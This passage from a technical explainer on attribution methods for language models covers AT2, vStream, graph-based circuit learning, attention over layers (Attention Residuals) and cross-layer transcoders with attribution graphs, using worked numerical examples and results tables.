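The logarithm in step 3 maps probabilities from the range 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, where a linear prediction fits better. The coefficients start out equal, so the initial score is the same as averaged attention.

Collecting the data takes 2,000 × 32 = 64,000 forward passes. Fitting a separate surrogate for each of 2,000 prompts, with 32 ablations per prompt, would take just as many, so training AT2 saves passes only for researchers who want to study more than 2,000 prompts. They can skip the training for a few popular models, because the AT2 package's page on PyPI, a public collection of Python software, links to ready-made coefficients.

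Doubling every coefficient leaves the correlation unchanged, so AT2's scores rank sources but don't predict how far the probability of Y would fall. A researcher would have to rescale the scores using measured effects for them to meet Madsen and colleagues' definition of faithfulness.

### Comparing scores with ablations

Cohen-Wang and colleagues grade attribution methods with two measures. The top-k drop shows whether a method finds the most important sources:

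top-k drop = log p(Y | full prompt) − log p(Y | prompt without the k highest-scoring sources)

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) also tests the scores of less important sources. It is computed by running many random ablations, adding up the scores of the sources that remain in each, and taking Spearman's rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of Y. An LDS of 1 means the sums rank the ablations in the same order as the probabilities.

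In an invented example with three sources and three heads, source B contains the answer, and the learned coefficients are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.

| Source | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Averaged attention | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.11 |

Let the probability of Y be 0.72 with all three sources, and let four ablations give these results:

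| Sources kept | Probability of Y | Sum of averages | Sum of learned scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| B and C | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| A and C | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.27 |

The learned scores put only the last two ablations in the wrong order, which gives an LDS of 0.8, compared with 0.4 for averaged attention. The difference in the top-1 drop is larger. Removing B, which has the highest learned score, gives a drop of log(0.72 / 0.05) = 2.67, while removing A, which has the highest average attention, gives log(0.72 / 0.60) = 0.18.

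### How AT2 performed

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and three question-answering datasets, where the sources were parts of the supplied text. They also tested DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a small distilled model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and included parts of that reasoning as sources. They used 400 prompts from each dataset and k = 5 for the top-k drop.

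AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and the gradient baseline on both measures. It did about as well as surrogates fitted to each prompt with many ablations, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. Coefficients trained on a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those trained on the task itself, and coefficients trained on single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

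The gradient baseline was fairly weak. It sums the absolute values of the gradient at a source's tokens but, unlike EAP, doesn't multiply the gradient by the change that an ablation would cause. The result therefore doesn't show that AT2 would beat a method such as EAP-IG.

AT2's clearest advantage is speed. It often has to recompute the attention weights because fast implementations of attention don't store them. Even then, it took less than half as long as one forward pass of Llama-3.1-8B and less than an eighth as long as one backward pass. A surrogate needed at least 32 forward passes to perform similarly.

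Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to shorten prompts. Each HotpotQA question comes with several passages, two of which contain the answer, and most of the others are distractors. Keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and asking again improved the answers more than choosing passages by averaged attention or a 32-ablation surrogate. This is evidence that the scores are useful, but only weak evidence that they are faithful, because a faithful method would give a high score to a distractor that caused a wrong answer, and the distractor would stay in the prompt.

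### Why averaging fails on Phi-3.5-mini

In one example, Phi-3.5-mini was asked about Neil Rackers's shortest field goal in a football report. It listed his three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. Head 4 in layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the report, while head 22 in layer 6 and head 10 in layer 25 attended to text that seemed unrelated. Attention averaged over all heads was highest on an apparently arbitrary token. AT2 and a surrogate using 256 ablations both highlighted the relevant tokens.

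The learned coefficients may explain why this happens with Phi in particular. Its largest coefficients are concentrated in the middle layers, whereas those of Llama-3.1-8B and the distilled reasoning model are spread more evenly across all layers. Averaging attention over all of Phi's layers therefore mixes a few useful layers with many less useful ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. A simple test would be to average only the middle layers and measure how much the gap to AT2 shrinks.

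A large coefficient doesn't prove that a head carries the information. If two heads attend to the same tokens but only one affects the output, their attention weights predict the effect of masking those tokens equally well, so training may give a large coefficient to either one. To find out which head the model uses, a researcher has to ablate the heads themselves.

### What a linear score trained on ablations misses

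Cohen-Wang and colleagues use ablations both to train AT2 and to test it. They test it on new prompts, often from a different dataset, so its good results aren't due to memorised examples. But training and testing use the same kind of intervention, so the results don't show whether AT2 would also predict the effect of replacing one name with another. Masking half the tokens also gives the model text unlike its usual input. The top-5 drop is less affected because it removes only five sources.

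Like the averaged gradients of EAP-IG, a linear score can't distinguish interchangeable sources from sources that are both necessary. Suppose the output is 1 if the model can read the answer in source A or source B, and 0 otherwise. With A present, the output is always 1. Without A, it is 1 only when B remains, which is half of the time. The best weight for A is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the same goes for B. If the model instead needs both sources, the output is 1 half of the time with A present and always 0 without it, so both weights are again 0.5. In either case, the best linear prediction has a correlation of only 0.82 with the actual output.

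AT2 is also limited by having to build its score from attention. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that a model attends to tokens that inform its whole distribution over next tokens. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the heads are likely to attend to evidence for both. When the model then outputs "cat", AT2 may give a high score to a token that made "dog" more likely.

AT2 also uses only the attention from positions where the model generates Y. In the running example, some heads detect the repeated name by attending from the second "John" to the first. AT2's features don't include that step, so the first "John" can get credit for it only if other heads attend to that token from the last position. For the same reason, AT2 can't show the route the influence takes. It gives a score for each input token and a coefficient for each head, but no edges between components.

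Finally, a source can influence a statement without supporting it. In one of the HotpotQA responses, Phi-3.5-mini claimed that the magazine *Right On!* closed before *Castle of Frankenstein*, but in the same answer dated the closures to about 2011 and 1975, respectively. A faithful score for that claim would identify the text that led the model to it, but that text would mislead a reader who took it as a citation.

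### Extending the method to images

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to models that reason in writing about an image. Its method, vStream, shows which parts of the image influenced each reasoning step while the model is still generating the next one. vStream uses DINOv3, a separate vision model, to divide the image into 16 to 128 regions, such as objects and blocks of text. As in AT2, a linear predictor combines the heads' attention to each region using one coefficient per head, so a model with 32 layers of 36 heads requires 1,152 coefficients.

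The training data again consist of 2,000 examples with 32 random masks each, and training takes about 4.5 hours on one GPU. Replacing the linear predictor with larger neural networks did not improve accuracy. The table shows averages over five kinds of task for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, one of four models in the study.

| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
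| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Gradient | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Token activation maps | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| vStream | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

Learning the coefficients raised the LDS from 0.40 to 0.72. vStream improves only slightly on relevance propagation and token activation maps, which use the model's intermediate activations. On coding tasks, token activation maps did better on both measures (0.72 and 1.06, against 0.69 and 0.91 for vStream). vStream's main advantage over those methods is that it is roughly 80 to 110 times faster.

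The LDS of 0.31 looks too high for random scores, probably because they are all positive. Their sum grows with the number of regions left in the image, and so does the probability of the original text. This raises the LDS of any method with positive scores. Averaged attention is only 0.09 better than random scores on this measure, and an LDS is hard to interpret without a random baseline.

Kang and colleagues want vStream to help users notice reasoning that has no basis in the image, but they trained it only on examples where the model's final answer was correct. Attention may relate differently to influence when the model invents a detail, which is when users most need the scores to be right. To highlight parts of a region, vStream divides the region's score according to the attention map of a different model, DINOv3, so the highlighting within a region doesn't show what the reasoning model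 used.

### Learning to recognise circuit edges

Tan and colleagues train a predictor that scores the edges of the computation graph instead of the input tokens. Their method, Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), uses transformers that researchers have trained to carry out a known program, so that the correct circuit is known in advance. GCL works as follows:

1. Run the transformer on clean and corrupted prompts, and compute gradients in the clean run. This gives six vectors for each edge: the sender's output in both runs, the edge's message in both runs, the gradient at the receiver, and that gradient translated back to the sender.
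2. Build a second graph in which every edge of the first one becomes a node. Connect two of these nodes if one edge leads into the component where the other begins.
3. Apply a graph neural network, which repeatedly updates each node's vector using the vectors of its neighbours. This exchange is called message passing.
4. Combine the results over token positions and prompts, and convert them into one probability per edge that the edge belongs to the circuit.

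Training compares these probabilities with the known circuits. The six vectors include everything EAP uses. Message passing adds information about other edges, which a predictor needs if the effect of one edge depends on another. Two edges into the same component aren't neighbours in the second graph, but they can exchange information in two steps through an edge out of that component.

Collecting enough distinct circuits was difficult. Tan and colleagues started with 84 cases from InterpBench, a set of transformers with known circuits, and discarded 48 because their circuits duplicated others in the set. They tried to create 30 new cases, but only 8 of the resulting transformers reproduced their program's behaviour. This left 25 cases for training, in only 7 groups of related programs, and 16 unrelated cases for testing.

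### How well GCL finds known circuits

On the 16 test cases, GCL had a median edge AUROC of 0.946, so in a typical case a true circuit edge outscored a random edge outside the circuit about 95% of the time. Without message passing, the median was 0.926. The difference of 0.020 isn't much larger than the standard deviation between training runs, which was about 0.014.

Tan and colleagues also adapted PGExplainer, a method for explaining the predictions of graph neural networks. It uses a small network to score each edge from the transformer's weights. The scores determine which edges carry corrupted messages, and the small network is trained to keep the transformer's output close to its clean output. The adapted method reached a median of 0.950. It is trained from scratch for each case and uses known circuits only to choose its settings, so its result shows that a mask fitted to one case can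 find the circuit, as edge pruning does, but isn't evidence that knowledge of circuits transfers between models.

EAP-IG, which needs no training, had a higher median than both. GCL also looks weaker on measures that emphasize the top of the ranking. In the next table, each method had to select a circuit no larger than the true one. Precision is the median share of selected edges that are in the true circuit, and recall is the median share of the true circuit that the method found. The last column is the average area between the circuits' faithfulness curve and perfect faithfulness, so lower is better.

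| Method | Precision | Recall | Distance from full faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCL | 0.534 | 0.462 | 0.179 |
| GCL without message passing | 0.381 | 0.300 | 0.190 |
| Adapted PGExplainer | 0.500 | 0.487 | 0.105 |
| ACDC | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.043 |
| EAP | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.168 |
| EAP-IG | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.054 |

A high edge AUROC can come with low precision because circuits contain few edges. If 15 of a graph's 262 edges belong to the circuit, an AUROC of 0.946 means that the average circuit edge ranks below 5.4% of the other 247, or about 13 edges. The top 15 can then include many wrong edges. Message passing improves precision more than it improves AUROC, and the gain in precision is better evidence that it helps.

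The selected version of GCL combines neighbours by graph convolution, with fixed weights that depend only on the number of connections. Tan and colleagues also tried graph attention, in which the graph network (not the transformer under study) learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Switching from convolution to attention, with nothing else changed, lowered the median from 0.946 to 0.903, but the attention results varied so much between training runs (standard deviation 0.054) that the two versions may be equally good. With attention on the original computation graph, the median was 0.953, and removing all connections barely changed it (0.947).

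A more flexible design, DAGformer, lets each component attend to everything upstream and downstream of it. Two versions of this design scored only 0.862 and 0.842. Another version, which let every component attend to every other one, scored 0.931 in cross-validation on the training cases but only 0.816 on the test cases. Seven groups of related programs are probably too few to train such a flexible network.

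The results also depend on how the AUROC is computed. The figures so far come from circuits of ten fixed sizes. When Tan and colleagues instead used every possible score threshold, cross-validation selected a version with graph attention. Its median AUROC was 0.945, or 0.858 without message passing. ACDC, EAP-IG and EAP scored higher, at 0.979, 0.975 and 0.960, and the adapted PGExplainer fell to 0.887.

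All of these results come from small, partly artificial transformers. The largest test graph has 1,520 edges, compared with about 32,000 in GPT-2 small. The test models also lack the normalisation layers that rescale the residual stream in ordinary transformers, so each edge's message is an exact linear function of the sender's output. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to this setting. For each new case, GCL needs about as much transformer computation as EAP, so there is no practical reason yet to replace EAP-IG with it.

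### Where the training labels come from

A predictor trained on known circuits depends on the quality of its labels. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) searches for circuits in models with up to 70 billion parameters. The nodes are learned features rather than whole components. The method groups related features into clusters, and a graph attention network predicts which clusters belong to the circuit. The method then searches only those clusters in detail and uses ablations to remove unnecessary features.

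Uddin and colleagues obtain the predictor's training labels "through exhaustive search on small models" or from experts who annotate circuits by hand. Exhaustive search is possible only for very small graphs because, by their estimate, the computation grows as 2ⁿ for n nodes. A graph with 40 nodes has about a trillion subsets to test, and their dictionary for GPT-2 small has 6,144 features. A predictor trained on such small graphs may not learn much about circuits in a model with 70 billion parameters. Experts can annotate larger graphs, but their labels record which circuits people find convincing, so a predictor trained on them could learn to produce maps that are plausible but not faithful.

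The reported results are not enough to answer this question. On modular arithmetic, where the model adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113, circuits of 49 to 347 features kept 91% of the model's accuracy. Earlier work identified a circuit for this task in small transformers, but that circuit can't be used as the correct answer for Llama-70B. The method also omits attention-head circuits, so its maps don't show how information moves between token positions.

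Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that their validation is circular, because ablations help select the circuit and then confirm it. Clustering reduces the number of search steps from 2ⁿ to about n² log n, but the search can miss an important feature if the trained network rejects the cluster that contains it. Ablations wouldn't reveal this error when another feature performs the same function, since the selected circuit would still work. Testing the trained network on unseen models with known circuits, as Tan and colleagues did, would show how often it makes such mistakes.

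## Reading influence in models that attend over their own layers

An attention head averages over token positions. Some language models from 2026 also average over depth, with each layer giving a learned weight to every earlier layer it reads from. In an ordinary transformer, researchers must estimate the strength of connections between layers by patching or from gradients. In the newer models, they can read a number for each connection from the forward pass, but they still need to check whether it predicts the effect of removing the connection.

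### Attention Residuals

*Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026), a technical report from the developers of the Kimi language models, replaces the plain sum in the residual stream, where every output has a weight of 1, with a weighted average. Count each attention or MLP sublayer as one layer, and write v_0 for the token's embedding and v_i for the output of layer i. The input to layer l is

h_l = Σ α_{i→l} v_i, summed over i = 0, …, l − 1

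α_{i→l} = exp(w_l · RMSNorm(v_i)) / Σ_j exp(w_l · RMSNorm(v_j))

Here w_l is a vector learned for each layer, and RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Raschka, in an explainer also titled *Attention Residuals*, points out that w_l is the same for every token, but the weights still vary between tokens because the outputs do. Every w_l starts at zero, so training begins with equal weights.

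The change was meant to improve training, not interpretability. A plain sum grows with depth, so later layers have to produce larger and larger outputs to have any influence. In the Kimi Team's experiments, an ordinary model needed about 1.25 times as much compute to reach the same loss as a model with the change.

Storing every earlier output is expensive in a large model, so the block version groups the layers. It adds up the outputs within each block and computes weights only for the block totals:

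b_n = Σ v_j, summed over the layers j in block n

A layer inside block n reads from the embedding, the totals of blocks 1 to n − 1, and the running total of its own block. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (Su, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 divides its 93 transformer layers into 8 blocks, so a layer reads from at most 9 sources. Each K3 layer has two sublayers, so about 23 sublayer outputs in a block share one weight. The blocks in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) are smaller, with eight sublayers each. In either model, a reader can't tell from the weights which component in a block mattered.

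Some alternatives to the plain sum, such as hyper-connections, do not provide such weights. Hyper-connections carry several residual streams and add each new output to them. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) calls this implicit mixing, because the streams combine earlier outputs instead of keeping each one separate.

### What the weights leave out

The Kimi Team plotted the average weights of a model with 16 attention and 16 MLP sublayers and said the pattern showed "information pathways". Each layer gave the most weight to the output just before it, the embedding kept some weight throughout, and attention sublayers drew on a wider range of sources than MLP sublayers. The team did not test this interpretation by removing sources from the trained model.

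The paper's separate training runs suggest that distant sources matter more than they appear to in the plot. When each layer could read only the embedding and the eight most recent outputs, the loss was 1.764, barely below the ordinary model's 1.766. The loss fell to 1.737 when each layer could read all earlier outputs. Replacing the token-dependent weights with fixed ones raised it to 1.749, so an average over tokens also hides variation that the model uses.

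As with attention over tokens, a source's contribution depends on the length of its vector as well as its weight. RMSNorm removes length from the calculation of the weights, but the weights multiply the original vectors. Suppose the embedding is (2, 0), an earlier output is (0, 10) and w_l is (0.5, 0). The normalised vectors are (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41), their scores are 0.71 and 0, and the weights are 0.67 and 0.33. The contributions are (1.34, 0) and (0, 3.3), so the earlier output contributes about two and a half times as much as the embedding with half the weight.

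A source can also affect a layer by changing the weights. Let M be the measure of the behaviour, g its gradient with respect to the layer's input h, and z_i the score of source i before the softmax. Su splits the gradient for that source into two terms:

∇M with respect to v_i = α_i g + α_i (g · (v_i − h)) ∇z_i

The first term is the effect of the source's content with the attention weights held fixed. The second is the effect of the change in the source's score. A higher z_i moves the mixture towards v_i and reduces the weight on every other source.

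Attention over layers complicates path patching, which relies on a layer's input being a plain sum of earlier outputs. A researcher who replaces one output must decide whether to keep the attention weights from the clean run, which isolates the effect of the output's content, or recompute them. Gradient estimates such as edge attribution patching (EAP) can also miss the influence of a source whose attention weight α_i is close to zero, much as they do with saturated attention heads. The gradient has one term for the source's content and one for its effect on the attention weights, and both are multiplied by α_i.

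Su's own variant calculates the scores from only the last r coordinates of each source. A change outside those coordinates doesn't alter the weights, so it moves the layer's input by exactly α_i times the change. This makes its effect easier to trace. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters and eight blocks, the variant with r = 128 lowered the loss from 2.973 to 2.944.

The variant also spread the weights more evenly. Su measures this by the effective number of sources, the exponential of the weights' entropy, which is 1 if one source has all the weight and k if k sources share it equally. With r set to 64, this number rose from 3.6 to 5.5 at the model's final read. The way a model calculates its scores therefore partly determines how concentrated a map of its depth weights looks.

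### Removing one family of sources

Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, compared depth weights with the effects of ablations in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 28 transformer layers and the block version of Attention Residuals. The test used 200 prompts, each of which listed two to four pairs, such as a name and a colour, then asked for the value paired with one of the names. The model scored four candidate answers and chose correctly on 54% of the prompts, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

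Javadov divided the sources into four families: the embedding, the most recent completed block, all older blocks, and the current state, which is the running total of the unfinished block. The ablation sets one family's weights to zero and rescales the others to sum to one. Its effect is the average fall in the log-probability of the right answer.

The control was an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data with plain sums and then loaded into the code for Attention Residuals. This model had never learned any w_l, so the code sets w_l to zero and adds a bias of 3 to the current state's score. With S sources, the weights are

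current state: e³ / (S − 1 + e³)

each other source: 1 / (S − 1 + e³)

The current state's weight falls from 0.953 with two sources to 0.742 with eight, and averages 0.840 over the network. Javadov measured the same average in both the attention and the MLP sublayers. Removing the current state degraded performance by 8.24, while removing any other family degraded it by at most 0.02. Any ordinary model loaded in this way would produce the same plot of these weights, so the plot is not by itself evidence that the model relies on recent layers.

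The model trained with Attention Residuals gave different results:

| Source removed | Weight in attention | Cost in attention | Weight in MLP | Cost in MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Most recent completed block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Current state | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

In the MLP sublayers, the current state has more than twice the weight of the embedding, but removing the embedding increases the loss five times as much as removing the current state (6.38 versus 1.25). If the loss uses natural logarithms, the right answer becomes about 590 times less likely without the embedding and 3.5 times less likely without the current state. In the attention sublayers, the embedding has a weight of nearly 0.2 but hardly any effect.

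The weights are still somewhat informative. In both kinds of sublayer, the two families with the most weight also have the two largest drops in performance, but the family with the most weight has the second-largest drop.

Javadov detected no effect from the most recent completed block, despite its weight of about 0.09. Removing it from both kinds of sublayer worsened the result by 0.08 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 54.5%. But it changed the model's preferred answer on 9% of the prompts, compared with 0.5% in the control. The block therefore seems to affect individual answers in ways that cancel out in the averages.

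Splitting the network into thirds showed that almost all the harm from removing the embedding came from MLP sublayers in the first third. Older blocks mattered mainly to attention sublayers in the last third (1.73). Their small effect in the first third means little, because only one of the nine layers there has older blocks to read.

### How far the ablation result reaches

The rescaling step makes less difference than it seems to. Removing source i changes a layer's input from h to

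h′ = (h − α_i v_i) / (1 − α_i)

Each layer normalises its input before using it, which cancels the division by 1 − α_i. The experiment is therefore in effect a zero ablation of the edges from one family, and it may exaggerate their importance. In the first four layers, the embedding and the current state are the only sources, so removing the embedding leaves those layers with only the current block's outputs. Some of the 6.38 may reflect this unusual input rather than the loss of the embedding's information. Replacing the embedding's contribution with its average, or with its value on a matched prompt, would help to separate the two effects.

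The weights and the ablation effects were also measured on different sets of prompts and tokens. Javadov averaged the weights at the last token of correctly answered prompts, but the ablations covered all prompts and were not limited to that token, so they could also disrupt the processing of names and values earlier in the prompt, where the embedding may have had a different weight. Averaging over all 28 layers adds to the mismatch, because the embedding's effect is confined to the early layers. Comparing weights and ablation effects at the same layer and position would be a fairer test and might show closer agreement.

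Removing a pathway may have little effect even when its source carries information, because other pathways may substitute for it, as in self-repair. The results also come from one trained checkpoint and one synthetic task, on which the model was wrong almost half the time. Javadov acknowledges these limits, and adds that the experiment can't show whether the pattern depends on training from scratch, because it didn't include a model converted to Attention Residuals partway through training. The evidence is enough to reject the assumption that a larger depth weight always means a larger effect, but not to estimate how often this assumption fails in other models.

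### Comparing the weights with an even split

Average weights can also mislead because some sources are available to more layers than others. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in a related design called Attention Latent Feedback. Each sublayer keeps its usual input from the layers below but also reads the previous token's outputs from its own depth and every greater depth, weighted by a softmax like the one in Attention Residuals. The layers in these models still use plain sums, so the weights describe influence from the previous token rather than between layers at the same token.

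Suppose such a network has three sublayers and each splits its weight evenly. The first reads outputs 1, 2 and 3, the second reads outputs 2 and 3, and the third reads only output 3. The total weights are

output 1: 1/3 = 0.33

output 2: 1/3 + 1/2 = 0.83

output 3: 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 = 1.83

The deepest output receives 61% of all the weight without any learned preference for it.

Xiong and colleagues therefore compared the learned weights with even ones, counting each sublayer in proportion to how much it uses the feedback. In their model with 4.0 billion parameters, the mean depth of the sources was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is the last sublayer, while even weights would have given 0.70. The model clearly favored the shallower of the available outputs, although the value of 0.55 alone suggests little preference for any depth. The four nearest outputs received 64% of the weight, twice the 32% an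 even split would have given them.

The same correction applies to Javadov's weights. With two to eight sources, an even split would give the older blocks an average of 0.335, so most of their 0.368 in attention sublayers is due to their number. The embedding would receive 0.245. Its actual weight in the MLP sublayers was slightly lower (0.228), although it had the largest effect of any source. Comparing weights with an even split shows which sources the model has learned to weight more heavily, but doesn't measure how much its output depends on them.

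Xiong and colleagues also tested the feedback with interventions. They kept the terms from one transformer block, removed the other feedback terms without rescaling the weights, and calculated

share kept = (loss without feedback − loss with one block) / (loss without feedback − full loss)

The most useful middle block alone preserved 40% of the benefit, while the deepest quarter of the blocks together preserved 21%. In this case, the ablations and the weights both suggest that intermediate outputs matter more than the deepest ones. Some of this agreement comes from the method, because the ablations leave the original weights in place, and a block with little weight can then contribute only a little.

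Retraining avoids this problem by letting the model adapt to the sources it has. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the learned weights with an equal average of the four nearest outputs, the models kept between 89% and 94% of the reduction in loss. The learned weights therefore added little in these models, though the difference grew with model size. Restricting the feedback to the final state raised the smallest model's loss by 0.0061, compared with 0.0013 for the equal average.

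### Using depth weights to choose experiments

Like attention weights, depth weights are reasonable for choosing which connections to test first. It helps to keep them separate by layer and token, compare each weight with an even split over the available sources, and multiply it by the length of the source vector. A researcher can then ablate each chosen connection at the layer and token its weight came from.

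The test should record changed answers as well as the average loss. In the block version, finding the responsible component still requires patching the individual heads and MLP sublayers inside the block. If the model was converted from an ordinary transformer, the first check is whether its weights differ from the schedule that the conversion code set.

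## Tracing influence through a replacement model

The nodes in most of the maps so far are attention heads, MLP blocks or groups of layers. These units are hard to label because they are large, and one MLP block takes part in many unrelated tasks. Its neurons are little easier to label, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replace the MLP blocks with a more readable network trained to imitate them, then trace influence between its parts. They call the result a replacement model, and the graph they draw for one prompt an attribution graph. They tried the method on 18L, an 18-layer research model, and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

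### Training a cross-layer transcoder

A transcoder receives the same input as an MLP block and predicts the block's output. In between it has a long list of features, of which only a few are active on any token. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and at every later one. Write x_ℓ for the residual stream at layer ℓ and y_ℓ for the output of the real MLP block there. The transcoder computes

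a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_{k→ℓ} a_k, summed over layers k = 1, …, ℓ

where a_ℓ lists the feature activations at layer ℓ, E_ℓ is the encoder matrix and D_{k→ℓ} is the decoder matrix from layer k to layer ℓ. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖D_i‖ · a_i)

with the first sum over layers and the second over features. Here ‖D_i‖ is the length of everything that feature i writes, and λ and c are fixed numbers. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature costs little more than a moderately active one, so the penalty mostly limits how many features are active.

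The largest transcoder for 18L has 10 million features, about 88 of them active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, 235 of them active on average, and an error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder on one H100 GPU would take about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

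Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it promotes. They often group features with similar roles into a supernode. In a prompt containing the word "Digital", for example, three features respond to the word in different cases and contexts, and a researcher studying acronyms can treat them as one.

### How often the replacement model gives the same answer

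The simplest check is to run the model with the transcoder in place of its MLP blocks and attention running as usual, then compare the outputs with the original model's. The largest transcoder for 18L gave the same most likely next token as the original model on about 50% of test prompts. The prompts came from text like the training data, but Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Agreement on all text would probably be higher, because this filter removes the easy tokens.

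Errors accumulate in this run because a small mistake at layer 3 changes the input to layer 4, and the transcoder was not trained on such altered inputs. The replacement model gets half of the answers wrong, so it is too inaccurate to explain the original model's behavior on an arbitrary prompt, and the method adds a correction.

### Correcting the errors for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues build a separate local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model once and make two changes to the replacement:

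1. At every layer and token position, they add the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction, y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ, as a constant.
2. They freeze the attention patterns and the denominators of the normalisation layers at the values from the original run.

The local replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt. This is not evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way, because ŷ_ℓ + (y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ) equals y_ℓ whatever ŷ_ℓ is. A transcoder with random weights would also match exactly, but with larger corrections.

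A researcher can tell the two models apart by changing an input. Suppose the real block computes 2x and the transcoder has learned x + 3. At x = 2 the outputs are 4 and 5, so a correction of −1 makes the transcoder match the real block. If the researcher lowers x to 1 and keeps the same correction, the real block gives 2 and the corrected transcoder gives 3. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely the two models agree after such changes.

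### The weight of an edge

With attention and normalisation frozen, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. The input to a feature before its threshold, called its preactivation, is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. Each edge in the attribution graph is one of those contributions:

A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of the source feature and w(s → t) is its effective weight on the target. For a source in layer ℓ_s and a target in layer ℓ_t,

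w(s → t) = Σ d_{s,ℓ} · J_ℓ e_t, summed over ℓ = ℓ_s, …, ℓ_t − 1

Here d_{s,ℓ} is the vector the source writes at layer ℓ, e_t is the vector the target uses to read the residual stream, and J_ℓ maps e_t back to layer ℓ and the source's token position. J_ℓ includes every path through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, but excludes paths through other features, which have their own edges.

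In an invented example, the source and target are at the same token position with no attention head between them, so J_ℓ leaves the source's vectors unchanged. The source writes (0.2, 0.1) at each of two layers, and the target reads with (1, −0.5). The two written vectors sum to (0.4, 0.2), so the effective weight is 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the source's activation is 2, the edge's value is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

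One backward pass from a target gives the values of all its incoming edges. These values are exact only for the local replacement model, whereas gradient scores on the original model only estimate an edge's effect.

The graph also contains nodes for the input tokens, the output logits and the corrections. The correction nodes, called error nodes, have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can label them. When Haiku refused an obfuscated request to write malware, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues could see the features related to refusal but could not trace what had activated them.

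### Pruning, and the two scores that come with it

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To find the important part, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to sum to one. If A is the matrix of these rescaled edges, the matrix

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

adds up the strength of all paths between each pair of nodes. A node's influence is its total path strength to the output.

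An invented graph has an input token T, a feature F, an error node E and one logit. The edges to the logit are −0.2 from T and 0.6 from F, and the edges to F are 0.5 from T and 0.5 from E. After rescaling, T accounts for 0.25 of the logit's input and F for 0.75, while T and E each account for half of F's input. The influence of T is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, and that of E is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. T lowers the logit along one path and raises it along the other, but both paths add to its influence, so a high influence doesn't mean a large net effect.

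By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

Two scores measure how much of a graph the error nodes account for. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to input tokens, here 0.625. The completeness score looks at each node's incoming edges, takes the share that does not come from error nodes, and averages these shares with more influential nodes counting for more. The logit has a weight of 1 and no error input, while F has a weight of 0.75 and is half error, so the score is

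(1 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.75) = 0.79

A path that ends in an error node counts partially toward the completeness score but not toward the replacement score. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders for each layer had almost the same completeness score (0.78) but a replacement score of 0.37.

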